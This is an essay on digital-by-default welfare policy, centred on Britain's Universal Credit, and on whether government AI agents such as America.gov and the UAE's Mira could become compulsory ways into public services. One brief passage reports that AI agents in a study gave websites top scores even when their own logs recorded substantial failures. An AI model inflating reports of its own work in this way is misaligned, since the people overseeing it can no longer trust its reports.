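# What digital-by-default government teaches about AI agents becoming mandatory interfaces

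## What does digital by default mean, and when does a channel become mandatory?

Digital by default is a policy under which a government makes the online channel the normal way to use a public service and treats offices, phone lines and paper forms as exceptions. Britain adopted the policy under that name between 2010 and 2012. Many other governments have since moved benefit applications, identity checks and payments online, and some now automate part of the decision-making. The change is hardest on people who depend on welfare, because they may lose the money for rent or food if they cannot complete the online process. Governments have also begun to design AI agents, systems built on a language model that can hold a conversation and carry out steps such as filling in or submitting a form. A mandatory interface is a channel that people must use, either because the law requires it or because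 the alternatives have become unusable. An AI agent would be a mandatory interface if it became the only workable way to reach a service.

### Origins in Britain

In 2010 Francis Maude, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, asked the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to review Directgov, the government's main website for citizens. In *Directgov 2010 and Beyond*, Lane Fox (2010) told Maude that moving 30% of contacts with government services to digital channels would save more than £1.3 billion a year before costs, and that moving 50% would save £2.2 billion. At the time, an online application for a student loan still ended with the applicant printing and signing a 30-page document. Maude complained in the UK government's *Government welcomes proposals for digital public services* (2010) that people could not apply online for most benefits.

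Lane Fox wrote of "digital only services" and named student loans, car tax and claims for Jobseeker's Allowance (the unemployment benefit of the time) as the first wave. Ministers used a milder term. According to Hansard's *Tuesday 23rd November 2010* (2010), part of the official record of Parliament, Maude and a Treasury colleague had already written to departments that September about making digital "the default channel". The plans to make digital the default and to make it the only channel for some services therefore date from the same few weeks.

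The UK government's *Government Digital Strategy* (2013), first published in November 2012, formally defined digital by default as services "so straightforward and convenient" that everyone able to use them would choose to, while people unable to use them would not lose access. Most of the expected saving came from lowering the cost of each contact. A 2012 study of 120 local councils had put the average cost at £8.62 face to face, £2.83 by phone and 15 pence on the web. Ministers expected savings of £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year from central government's 650 or so transactional services, part of which would reach users through lower charges. More than 300 of those services had no digital channel at the time. The National Audit Office's *Digital Britain 2* (2013) noted that the savings estimate left out the cost of building the new services. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021),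 a study by the law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that Universal Credit, the benefit for people of working age, was the first service to launch under the policy.

### Digital only and assisted digital

The official definition depends on distinguishing people who can use a digital service from those who cannot. In an August 2012 government survey, 18% of British adults rarely or never went online, and two thirds of that group did not want to start. Among disabled people, 28% were offline.

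Officials planned to serve them through assisted digital, which means help from a person for someone who must still use the online service. Under the UK government's *Government approach to assisted digital* (2013), a helper in an office or on the phone would either enter the person's details or guide the person through entering them. Assisted digital is narrower than a fallback route, which is another way to complete the same step when the main channel fails, such as a paper form that a clerk can process. The helper and claimant still use the same online service, so if it rejects the claimant's address, the helper can't get past that step without a manual override, a power for staff on the spot to serve a person whom the system has rejected.

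A service is digital only when no other channel exists, or none that a person can use in practice. It may still come with plenty of assisted digital help.

The savings expected from digital by default gave government a reason to make digital channels mandatory. It was spending an estimated £4 billion a year on non-digital transactions and hoped to cut this to £1.3 billion. To reach the saving, officials wrote, "we must close existing alternative channels" as demand for them fell. The same policy paper gives an invented example of a benefit service for unemployed people, in which half of the users would complete the process alone and the other half would need help. The example is not a forecast, but the policy's planners assumed that the need for help among benefit claimants could be nearly three times the national offline rate.

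### Four degrees of compulsion

A channel can be optional, the default, compulsory in practice or compulsory in law, depending on what happens to someone who cannot or will not use it. If the channel is optional, that person can use another one and lose nothing. If it is the default, another route exists, but the person has to find it, ask for it or show that they need it. A channel is compulsory in practice when the rules still allow another route but the local office has closed, nobody answers the phone or staff send callers back to the website. It is compulsory in law when a statute or a binding programme rule requires people to use it to get the service.

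Legal compulsion is the easiest kind to identify. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert on extreme poverty, described several cases in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), the best-known early warning about digital welfare. India had made Aadhaar, its biometric identity number, mandatory for access to benefits and subsidies. Australia required jobseekers to report their activities on a digital dashboard, and a missed obligation could lead to a person's payments being suspended without any official looking at the case. In 2019, Kenya made a new biometric identity scheme a condition of government services. Its High Court then ruled in an interim order that registration had to be voluntary, but the government reportedly kept threatening to withdraw benefits from people who didn't register. Kenyans could therefore have come to different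 views on whether registration was compulsory, depending on whether they relied on the court's order or on what ministers said.

Compulsion in practice is harder to establish, because on paper a choice remains. Alston wrote that policies of "digital by default" or "digital by choice" usually turn into "digital only", and concluded that a genuine non-digital option should always exist. He drew on some 60 submissions from governments, civil society groups, academics and others in 34 countries, and on his own visits to Britain and the United States. This evidence is enough to show that such policies become digital only in many places, but not to estimate how often, and people with complaints had more reason than others to write to him.

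Some people who have the skills to use digital services also want other channels. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a 2024 survey in which just over half of respondents used digital tools for most of their dealings with government, while four in ten said they would prefer to deal in person or on paper. Only 19 of the 36 OECD countries with data had a government-wide strategy for making online, phone and in-person channels work together.

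### The steps of a claim

Alston found digital systems at work at nearly every stage of a benefit, so a person may get past one and fail at the next. A claim has six steps:

1. Learning of the benefit. The person has to know that it exists and that they might qualify.
2. Applying. This means a form and usually supporting documents. Designers often assume, Alston observed, that people have official papers to hand and can upload them.
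3. Proving identity. The person shows documents or undergoes biometric authentication, in which a machine compares a fingerprint, iris or face with a stored record. Years of manual labour can leave fingerprints unreadable.
4. Being assessed. A caseworker judges the claim, or software makes an automated decision with little or no human judgement.
5. Being paid, whether into a bank account, onto a card or, in the case of food rations, over a shop counter.
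6. Contesting an error. To do so the person must first understand the decision, and campaigners told Alston that the online portal for Universal Credit could obscure it.

Small failure rates add up across steps. If each of the first five steps succeeds for 97% of people, and failures at different steps are independent, about 86% of people get through all five (0.97⁵). About 14% fail at least once on the way to payment, although the official in charge of any single step sees a 97% success rate.

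This calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which is doubtful, because someone who reads poorly or has no internet connection at home will tend to struggle at several steps. In the extreme case, the same 3% of people fail at every step and everyone else succeeds, so the share of people affected falls from 14% to 3%. However, trying again does not help those 3%.

The difference grows when a step recurs. Take 100 people who must pass an identity check every month to be paid, again with a 97% success rate. Over a year they will miss about 36 payments. If the failures happen at random, about 31 people will miss at least one payment, and most of them will miss only one. If the same people fail every time, three people will miss all twelve. The monthly success rate is the same in both cases. A second attempt or a short grace period would repair most of the harm in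 the first case but none of it in the second, where people need another route. Real services lie somewhere between the two, but there is reason to expect failures to cluster among the same people. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) argue in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* that the frictions people meet in public services are both a source and a consequence of inequality. If so, the people who already have the least would be the most likely to fail again.

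### Errors and administrative burden

An exclusion error occurs when a service refuses or loses someone who is entitled to it, and an inclusion error occurs when it pays someone who is not. Measures against one often increase the other. Requiring an extra document, for example, stops some false claims but also some valid ones. Inclusion errors are easier to find, because a wrong payment stays in the accounts, where an auditor can come across it years later. A person who gave up on the upload page may go unnoticed unless somebody compares the number of claimants with the number of people entitled.

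That comparison gives the take-up rate, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) compiled American rates of nearly 100% for universal programmes such as Social Security pensions, about two thirds for food stamps, and 50% to 70% for Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. They attribute the gap mainly to means-testing, because a programme that must separate eligible from ineligible people has to impose more requirements on everyone who applies. The programmes also differ in other ways, such as stigma, so the gap does not measure the effect of paperwork alone. Experiments provide stronger evidence of that effect. When researchers helped people fill in applications for federal student aid, both applications and college enrolment rose sharply.

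Moynihan and his co-authors divided the administrative burden on people into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out about a programme and whether one qualifies; in one survey, 43% of those eligible for a large American tax credit had never heard of it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and renewals. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. Herd and Moynihan (2025) still use this division in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*.

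Moving a service online shifts these burdens among users. A confident user saves a bus fare and a morning in a queue. Someone who avoided food stamps because others might see them in the welfare office may find a web form a relief. A person without a computer has to learn a new system before they can fill in the same form. Governments seldom know whether users gain or lose overall, because only 10 of 36 countries in the OECD's data had a standard way to measure how much time and effort a service takes to use.

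Some burdens protect public money, and Moynihan and colleagues stress that many serve legitimate ends. They also argue that the level of burden is often a political choice presented as a technical one, and trace how it rose and fell in Wisconsin's Medicaid programme under three governors with different politics. A change of channel is also easy to present as technical. Alston heard of cases in which officials had moved services online without significant policy discussion, on the grounds that the matter was merely administrative.

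### What an AI agent changes

A web form asks fixed questions and checks the answers against set rules. A scripted chatbot does much the same through conversation, with the user picking from a menu and each choice opening another. IBM's *6 types of chatbots* acknowledges that the simplest kind is useless to someone whose need is not on the list. A chatbot built on a language model can take a question in the user's own words, but it answers only with text. An agent can also act. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that generative AI may describe what someone should do, while agentic AI can attempt to do it.

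Henry Newton-Dunn, in *Principles for using conversational and deterministic UI*, gives an example from the British government's design work. A user writes that they have hurt a leg, cannot work and are worried about money. The agent replies that they might be eligible for Universal Credit and, with permission, starts collecting what a claim requires. It then switches from conversation to buttons, such as "Yes" and "No" for whether the user already has a medical certificate, because the system needs an exact answer that the user can see and correct. His colleague Chris Downs, in *How might AI agents make work visible?*, proposes showing each job the agent plans to do as a separate task that the user can inspect or cancel.

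Agents vary widely in how much they do alone. Definitions vary too, as Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for agencies in New South Wales, acknowledges. The Canadian guide distinguishes four levels of autonomy, using meeting scheduling as its example. At the lowest level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it books the meeting itself under delegated permission. At the highest, it watches for changes and rearranges the meeting within set limits. In a benefit claim, the lowest level might mean pointing out the right form, and the highest might mean noticing a drop in earnings and reporting it.

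All three administrative costs could fall as a result. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) match each cost to something an agent can do: explain the rules in plain language, assemble the documents, or chase a reply for the claimant. They count ordinary consumer chatbots with web search as agents, and much of the help they describe comes from tools that people bring themselves. This help is optional at first, but it stops being optional if forms and deadlines come to assume that people have it and hardly anyone manages a claim without it. An agent that a department places in front of its own service can become mandatory much faster, because the department also decides whether the phone line and the office stay open.

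## How close are AI agents to being the required way into public services?

In early December 2026, none of the flagship AI systems in the United States, Britain or the United Arab Emirates was a required way into a public service. The American and British systems answer questions, but users must apply for services themselves. The Emirati system is meant to carry out whole procedures, but it does not open until March 2027. But an agent can become compulsory in practice without a law, through separate decisions about budgets, forms and queues.

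### What governments run and what they have announced

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that at launch the chatbot could answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, accept spoken questions in English, Spanish and French, and explain letters that users uploaded. Users didn't need an account or have to prove who they were. The chatbot could guide someone through an application but couldn't file it, so a person claiming a Social Security pension could find out where to apply but still had to apply to the agency.

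The administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*). TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* calls it a "single digital front door" and reports that it runs on two commercial language models, Gemini and Grok. From 2027 the site is due to handle forms, applications and renewals. Examples listed on the site include applying for a passport and enrolling in Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. At the launch, the president signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). The order doesn't require citizens to use the site, but whether it stays optional will depend on whether agencies maintain their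 own forms and phone lines after connecting their services.

The United Arab Emirates has a faster timetable. Ministers unveiled an agent called Mira on 23 November 2026, and *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) describes the plan. Mira will start with priority services, including residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. Officials aim to offer every government service through it by the end of 2027. Users would explain what they need in their own language, and Mira would work out which departments to involve, draw on information the government already holds and prepare the documents. It is also meant to act proactively, which would place it near the top of the Canadian guide's four levels of autonomy.

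Every service could be available through Mira whether the existing counters and apps stay open or close. The country's broader target is even less informative about access. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that agents would transform half of government sectors, services and processes within two years. The Cabinet approved a strategy for this in late November, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). The strategy's goals include training 80,000 federal employees in AI and cutting the time government operations take by at least half. A permit office whose staff use an agent to check files might count towards the target even if applicants still queue at the same counter.

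In Britain, GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services and points people to the right form. Computer Weekly's *From Whitehall to WhatsApp* reports that nearly 70% of users in early pilots found it helpful and about 65% were satisfied. These figures exclude people who could not or would not use a chatbot. The GOV.UK App, which the magazine describes as still in beta, combines AI chat with a digital wallet for documents such as driving licences.

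British designers have also worked on agents that would act for the user, but design examples such as Newton-Dunn's Universal Credit claim are not running services. Nearly half of central government services still involve manual or paper steps, according to Computer Weekly, so an agent could not complete those services alone. An executive at the software company Globant told the magazine that digital, phone and in-person routes should all keep running.

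Estonia and Ukraine have taken early steps. Estonia's Bürokratt connects AI assistants at more than 18 government organisations, so a person can state a need once and learn which steps and services it involves. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an early glimpse of agentic government and notes that the legal rules for fully autonomous public agents are still evolving. Ukraine's Diia.AI is a services platform built on agents. Mykhailo Fedorov, as minister of digital transformation, said the goal was a state in which "just one request or a single voice message" separates a need from its result. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, call the platform an early national step and mention no duty to use it.

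### Private chatbots as an unofficial channel

Many people already deal with government through AI tools that no government runs. Jordan and colleagues, who work at the World Bank, cite a survey in which 21% of Australians said they used generative AI to find information about government services. They also cite a Google study of 15 million conversations, in which the share of AI use devoted to government services and civic obligations in the United States was close to twenty times the share of time people spend on them. The absolute share is still small, at about 1% of requests to Gemini, according to a figure Schmitz and colleagues quote from the same research. People who see an AI summary above their search results are about half as likely to click through to a website. Jordan and colleagues conclude that AI is turning governments' online presence into a "de facto service channel", whether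 or not governments planned one.

Researchers tested how well AI works as a way into public services in 166 countries. To measure the quality of information, they asked four language models about 20 services, such as renewing an identity card or claiming unemployment benefit, in short English conversations. Other models then scored the answers from 0 to 10 on qualities such as how specific they were and whether they cited official sources. To measure access, the researchers had agents try to find the official online service for obtaining a birth certificate and reach the login. Some agents read the code of each page, while others looked at screenshots and clicked as a person would.

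Every country's average score was higher for information than for access, and the average gap was 2.37 points. Saudi Arabia and South Africa had the widest gaps, at 5.12 points each. The gap did not vary systematically with a country's wealth. Estonia came first overall, but several governments with strong conventional digital services did badly. Jordan and colleagues suspect that newer portals are harder for agents because they depend on heavy scripts and block automated visitors, though the study did not measure portal design directly. When a site blocks an agent, the user sees only that the task did not finish.

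The two tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so the size of the gap means little. A stricter rule for access could produce a gap in every country. The access test also covered only one service, ran from American servers and stopped before the login, so it cannot show whether an agent would complete a benefit claim. The agents scored their own attempts, and in early trials they gave sites 9 or 10 even when their logs recorded substantial failures. The researchers then tightened the scoring and had a second model audit the logs. Developers have since released stronger models, which may navigate poor websites more easily. Sites that block automated visitors will still stop these models unless they evade the controls.

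A government could exempt its own agent from the controls that block other agents. Some of these controls protect people from fraud, and Jordan and colleagues do not recommend removing them from logins or payments. They suggest registries of certified agents and a way for residents to authorise an agent to act for them. They also want automatic reviews based on clear principles, so that officials cannot use certification as a veto. If a registry listed only the government's own agent, anyone who wanted an agent's help would have to use that one.

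### The case for an agentic state

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for putting agents at the centre of government. Luukas Ilves was Estonia's chief information officer and has advised Ukraine's government on AI, according to a ComplexDiscovery article on the paper's second edition. The paper overlaps with the World Bank study, since Ilves, Manuel Kilian and Tiago Peixoto contributed to both.

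Their argument starts from the limits of earlier digitisation, which put paper forms online but left the organisation of government unchanged. Reformers then began to group services around life events such as the birth of a child. This suits common cases, but not a single mother without citizenship who gives birth away from home while facing insecure housing and an urgent medical problem. Designing a separate bundle for each such situation would cost too much. Even in Estonia, rebuilding services around major life events has cost millions of euros.

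In this account, agents remove the constraint because they can put together a service for one person at almost no extra cost. Someone whose house was damaged in a storm would explain the problem once, and an agent would file the insurance claim, apply for relief money and arrange an inspection. The agent could work by phone or text as well as on the web. It could also detect that someone was stuck halfway through a benefit application and offer a support call, or tell people about programmes they had never heard of. If this worked, the people worst served by standard forms would benefit most.

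Ilves and colleagues would also let agents decide routine cases and leave the complex ones to staff. One of their sample targets is to process routine benefit claims with more than 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. At exactly 97%, a programme with a million routine claims a year would get 30,000 wrong, so claimants would also need a good way to contest errors.

The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of such a service. It acknowledges that its view of reliability is fairly optimistic and that even the most advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment at the time of writing. It also leaves some difficult questions open, including whether the "right to a human" should be absolute or come with trade-offs, such as a longer wait or a cost, so that overuse does not make automated systems unviable. With such trade-offs, a human channel would still exist,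 but people who could not use the agent would have to wait longer or pay more for the only channel that worked for them.

### Compulsion through budgets and design

An optional agent can also become mandatory without anyone deciding that it should, by attracting most of the people who use the alternatives. Suppose a benefits office costs £200,000 a year and receives 20,000 visits, or £10 a visit. If an agent takes over four fifths of the visits and the office's costs stay the same, each remaining visit costs £50. The agent might cost only a few pence per use, which gives a manager a strong case for closing the office. But many of the 4,000 remaining visits will be from people for whom the agent does not work. British officials applied the same logic in digital by default when they planned to close older channels as demand fell.

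The design of a service can make an agent necessary in practice even if every other channel stays open. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) warns that if officials start designing public services around agents, citizens without one could be disadvantaged. A department has some reason to keep a form short when people fill it in by hand. Once most claimants have agents that can complete it from stored records, the department could ask for more documents, more frequent updates and faster replies. Claimants with an agent would hardly notice, but the paper form would become steadily harder to use. This is a prediction, and it depends on officials tolerating complexity that they could remove.

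So far, governments have built interfaces for agents mostly to share information. In January 2026 the US Government Publishing Office opened a preview of a server that lets agents read official documents, and India has done something similar for its official statistics. Neither replaces a service for the public. Jordan and colleagues point out that clear requirements, current information and stable web addresses usually help human readers as well as agents. Designing for agents therefore need not harm anyone else, as long as a person can still complete the same step without an agent.

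### When agents flood a service

Citizens' own agents could also change a service by making requests so easy to submit that officials start to restrict them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that making it easier to deal with government may substantially increase demand for services. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service.

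To find cases, they searched 12 countries across 13 areas of government. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 candidate services, further model calls gathered and challenged the evidence, and a human reviewer checked each case before it entered the dataset. A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make the request cheaper to submit.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
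- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

The result was 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials cited AI in 58 of them, and the other 26 relied only on outside sources. Justice and legal services accounted for 19 cases, and benefits and social protection for nine. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, some people applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates.

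Most of these cases are agentic only in a loose sense. In 87% of them, people used a language model to write text with little effort, and they almost always handled the rest of the process by hand. The study found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

The paper acknowledges that it cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the plotted series begin rising before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The paper argues that any other explanation would require officials and outside sources in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But the dataset includes only cases that someone attributed to AI, which weakens this argument. Officials may also share a motive, since an overstretched office may find it easier to blame AI than its own staffing. The method probably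 misses some real cases too, because a long AI-written complaint is easy to recognise but a short benefit form filled in by an agent looks like any other.

In 56% of the cases, officials responded explicitly to the surge. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made requests harder to submit in 14 and made small changes to the service's design in 13. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses. Earlier surges led to identity checks and limits on the number of claims per person. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and do not expect services to collapse, but they worry more about how officials will respond. Fees, limits and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, while a redesign can take years, so officials facing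 a sudden surge may restrict access. Such restrictions tend to deter people who are poorer or less confident online.

An agent becomes more valuable when officials respond to a rise in requests with extra questions, supporting documents or online hurdles, which software may handle more easily than a person under stress. Even picture puzzles designed to keep out bots no longer reliably do so. More claimants would then have a reason to use an agent, which could increase the number of requests again. Other restrictions don't have this effect. An in-person check makes an agent less useful, because software cannot attend an appointment. A fee applies whether or not someone uses an agent, and in many places the law forbids charging one for welfare applications.

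To avoid this outcome, Schmitz and colleagues recommend checking now which services are most exposed, clarifying which responses the law allows, and building digital identity into the services at greatest risk. With a reliable identity check, officials could limit requests per person instead of discouraging everyone, and could fill in information the government already has. But the check would become a mandatory step, and people who could not pass it would need another way to use the service.

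### Unequal agents and public ones

If agents become necessary in practice, it will matter who has one and how well it works. Sharp and colleagues divide agentic inequality into differences in availability, quality and quantity. Availability includes being able to afford an agent and use it in one's own language. Quality includes reliability and access to outside systems. Quantity matters because being able to run many agents at once is closer to having a workforce than to having a better tool. Wealthier people might use premium agents to get better results from healthcare or the courts. People with fewer alternatives would probably depend more on whatever agent they had, and would suffer more when it failed.

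The argument is conceptual, and the paper says that the technologies most likely to drive such inequality remain largely unmeasured. The argument also applies less directly to benefits than to markets. Two companies negotiating a price are in competition, but when two people both qualify for a benefit, one person's better agent does not cancel the other's entitlement.

Claimants do, however, share caseworkers, appeal hearings and a budget. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If agents helped many more entitled people to claim, that would correct a long-standing failure to reach them. But if ministers then cut payments or narrowed eligibility to contain the cost, people without an agent would face the cuts without having had that help.

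The main reply is that governments could provide agents themselves. Sharp and colleagues accept that public agents could fill in forms and pursue people's entitlements for them, easing burdens that fall hardest on people with low incomes. Falling costs might also make a good enough agent affordable for most everyday tasks. They discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is owed an adequate agent as a matter of justice. A government could run such an agent or subsidise private ones, but they warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and lock the state in to that provider.

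A free public agent would solve the problem of price, but it would do less for people who have no phone, cannot explain their situation to a machine or do not trust the department with more information. It would also weaken one of the main objections to closing other channels, because officials could point out that everyone had a free agent. A public agent could therefore widen access while making it more likely that people would be required to use an agent, especially if its funding came out of the budget for phone lines and offices.

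## What happened when British welfare claims moved online?

Most people who started a Universal Credit claim online finished it, but many needed help. In the main official survey of early claimants, only about half had claimed online on their own. Others relied on a relative or a jobcentre adviser, or lost days of benefit before they finished the form. About a third of registrations never became claims.

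Universal Credit began in 2013 and replaced six older benefits and tax credits with one monthly payment. Its fully digital version started in South London in November 2014 and reached every jobcentre in Great Britain by December 2018. Some people can start a claim by telephone, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) requires claimants to have an online account to manage their claim.

### From account to first payment

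*You reap what you code*, a 2023 study by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, follows a claim screen by screen and compares it with the law. The applicant first chooses a username, password and security questions, and confirms an email address and phone number with a code. The applicant then sees a message that the account has been created and that they have 28 days to make a claim.

Applicants then work through a to-do list with headings such as nationality, housing, earnings, savings, health and bank details. They can log out and return later without losing their answers. Couples open separate accounts and join them with a code. After completing every heading, applicants check each answer, accept a page of responsibilities and tick a declaration that warns of prosecution for giving wrong information. The "Submit claim" button appears only after these steps.

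In a 2020 case the Upper Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, ruled that no claim exists until the applicant presses that button. Each day of delay usually costs a day's benefit, but the account screen doesn't show this. One claimant told CPAG that they had waited two or three weeks for a reply before finding that one or two items were still unfinished. A professional benefits adviser made the same mistake with their own claim.

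Figures released under freedom of information law suggest that such losses were common. In the year to February 2023, about a fifth of claimants lost at least one day of benefit between starting and submitting their claim, and 4% lost 15 days or more. In the same period, about a third of the 2.9 million registrations, or nearly a million, never led to a claim. Not all of these were people shut out of the system, since some will have registered twice, found a job or realised they didn't qualify. The tribunal thought many of those who registered but never claimed were probably vulnerable people without a computer or experience of online systems, though it acknowledged the lack of evidence. DWP told CPAG that it had not commissioned regular reporting on abandoned claims.

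Applicants also had to prove their identity, at first through an online service called Verify. In DWP's *Universal Credit Full Service Survey* (2018), 45% had used Verify successfully and 30% had tried and failed, so two in five of those who tried it failed. Applicants could instead prove their identity in person at a jobcentre, but they had to book an interview and travel to it.

New claimants then agree a "claimant commitment" with a work coach, a jobcentre official who supports and monitors their search for work. About one in six online claimants had trouble arranging the jobcentre interview. The first payment normally comes about five weeks after the claim. In a July 2018 paper for the programme's board, DWP (2018) reported that 81% of first payments were made in full and on time, so nearly one new claimant in five waited longer or initially received too little. The figure for all payments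 was 91%.

### Who could claim alone?

The research company IFF carried out the 2018 survey for DWP. In March and April 2017 it telephoned 1,014 people who had started a claim three to four months earlier. Of these, 54% had claimed online without help and 21% with help, most often from a friend or relative. Another 20% had registered at a jobcentre with a work coach, and 3% by phone.

The report's summary states that 98% claimed online, but the figure from respondents' own answers is 74%. The gap could be explained if work coaches entered people's details into the same online system. If so, the higher figure measures how many claims passed through the system and is weak evidence of how many people could use it.

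Lack of internet access explains only a small part of the difficulty, since 96% of claimants had regular access somewhere, though nearly a third used a mobile phone for access at home. Among those who had not claimed online, 26% said they were unfamiliar with computers or the internet, 16% had no access and 14% worried about making a mistake.

People who claimed online had the most trouble providing the information that the benefit required. Gathering details and documents was difficult for 32%, entering housing costs for 28%, and working out income or expenses for 25%. Fewer found the application hard to navigate (21%) or said the website had crashed (16%). A paper form would have asked for much of the same information, so the move online did not cause all of these problems.

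Online claimants with a long-term health condition were more likely to find the process difficult (38%) than those without one (25%). Overall, 43% of respondents said they had needed more support to set up their claim.

These figures probably understate the difficulty, because the survey covered only people who had succeeded in claiming and left out anyone who gave up on the form. Fewer than half of the people IFF tried to reach took part.

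DWP's *Digital Skills, Channel Preferences and Access Needs* (2024) is newer and has a much larger total sample. Ipsos interviewed 7,998 people across ten benefits between March and June 2023, but only 553 of them were Universal Credit claimants. Of those 553, 57% said they could apply for or manage their benefit online alone, and another 33% said they could with help.

The rise from 54% to 57% is within the margin of error for samples of this size. IFF also asked what people had done, whereas Ipsos asked what they could do. The surveys are therefore not good evidence that claiming became easier in those six years, but both suggest that more than two in five claimants did not or could not manage alone. Only 13.2% of the people Ipsos approached took part, and Ipsos warns that those unable to respond may be more likely to have low digital skills.

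*Precarious Experiences* (Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 Universal Credit claimants and a survey of another 66, conducted over a year that began in late summer 2020. Claimants described how the digital channel could add to an imbalance of power between them and DWP when their circumstances had already left them less able to cope. Some design choices also made it harder to get help from the people around them. The researchers asked participants about four possible changes, including letting claimants delegate access to someone else and letting a helper view their online account with them in real time. Outside software could not connect to Universal Credit, so a charity could not build an app that filled in the account for a client.

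The study had only 77 participants, some of whom the researchers recruited through Twitter and a paid online research panel. Only 15 had needed help with their first claim, a much lower share than DWP's survey suggests. The participants who reported frustrations were therefore probably more confident online than most claimants.

### Where the form departed from the law

Some claimants lost money despite using the website correctly, because the form did not match the benefit's rules. For example, the law doesn't require claimants to have a bank account, but they cannot finish the online form without entering account details. The system accepts generic details after three failed attempts, but CPAG found that DWP did not tell applicants this on the form or anywhere else. People without an account could phone for help, and DWP could pay them through a friend's account or with a voucher. One Ukrainian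 refugee followed official advice that she needed an account and did not complete her claim until nine days after she arrived in Britain.

The ban on blank answers also made a legal protection nearly unusable, although it remains in law. Under the regulations, someone who submits an incomplete or "defective" claim has at least a month to correct it and keeps the original start date. On a paper form, a person could leave a difficult box empty and send the missing information later. The online form doesn't accept a claim with a required answer missing, and DWP itself said that it was "almost impossible" to make a defective claim. An applicant who has to look up a figure therefore loses benefit until they find it.

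Other problems came from questions the form left out. The law allows DWP to backdate a claim by up to a month if, for example, a disability prevented the person from claiming sooner, but the form doesn't ask when the claim should start. Claimants had to know that backdating existed and request it separately, and DWP refused every request that arrived after it had decided the claim. In 2022 the Upper Tribunal rejected that practice in the case of a young autistic man whom CPAG represented. DWP had permission to appeal when CPAG published its study.

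Housing costs worked in a similar way. Single private renters under 35 without children usually receive a lower rate, based on the cost of a room in a shared home. The law exempts people on certain disability benefits, some care leavers and people who have spent at least three months in supported homeless accommodation. The form doesn't ask about any of these exemptions, although DWP already knows who receives disability benefits. After one adviser got a disabled client's payment corrected, the case manager said the client would have to post a reminder in the online journal every month.

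The regulations allow certain people to claim up to a month before they become eligible, and under DWP's own legal guidance these include young people about to turn 18 and leave care. The software could not accept early claims, so a young person could prepare everything with a social worker but had to submit the claim on or after their birthday. Some didn't return to it for two or three weeks. DWP argued that the regulations allowed it to accept early claims but didn't require it to.

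CPAG campaigns on benefits, brings test cases and hears from advisers whose clients have problems, so its cases can't show how much money claimants lost overall. But its evidence about the form doesn't depend on those cases, because anyone can check what the form asks, and DWP confirmed in writing that several of the gaps existed. By 2023 DWP had promised to add some of the missing housing questions, so the current form may be better.

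These losses would not appear in a count of abandoned claims, because a disabled tenant who receives the lower housing rate is recorded as a successful claimant.

### What the online system did well

In the 2018 survey, 57% of those who claimed online found it easy, and 79% of respondents found the journal easy to use. Claimants use the journal, which is part of their online account, to exchange messages with officials and record what they have done. Howes and Mears, in *Digitalisation and rights in universal credit*, describe how advisers once had to sort through a client's bag of decision letters to work out why a payment was wrong. The online account can keep that history in one place and in order.

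DWP's 2018 board paper also reported that satisfaction had risen by seven percentage points to 79%, and that complaints had fallen from one per 625 claimants in April 2017 to one per 1,429 in May 2018. But complaint rates exclude claimants who don't know how to complain. Among survey respondents who had claimed other benefits before, 34% thought Universal Credit was easier to claim and 45% disagreed.

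The online system faced its hardest test in spring 2020, when the first Covid lockdown put large numbers of people out of work within weeks. DWP's *Universal credit statistics to 10 January 2019* (2019) reported 64,000 claims in the busiest week up to that date. Claims rose far above that level during the lockdown, and the system handled them. A process built around office appointments could hardly have grown so quickly, especially when people had to stay at home. This is the best argument for the digital design, because a slower system would have left many people without any income.

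Software provided only part of the extra capacity. DWP also temporarily relaxed some of its evidence checks, which removed work that staff normally did.

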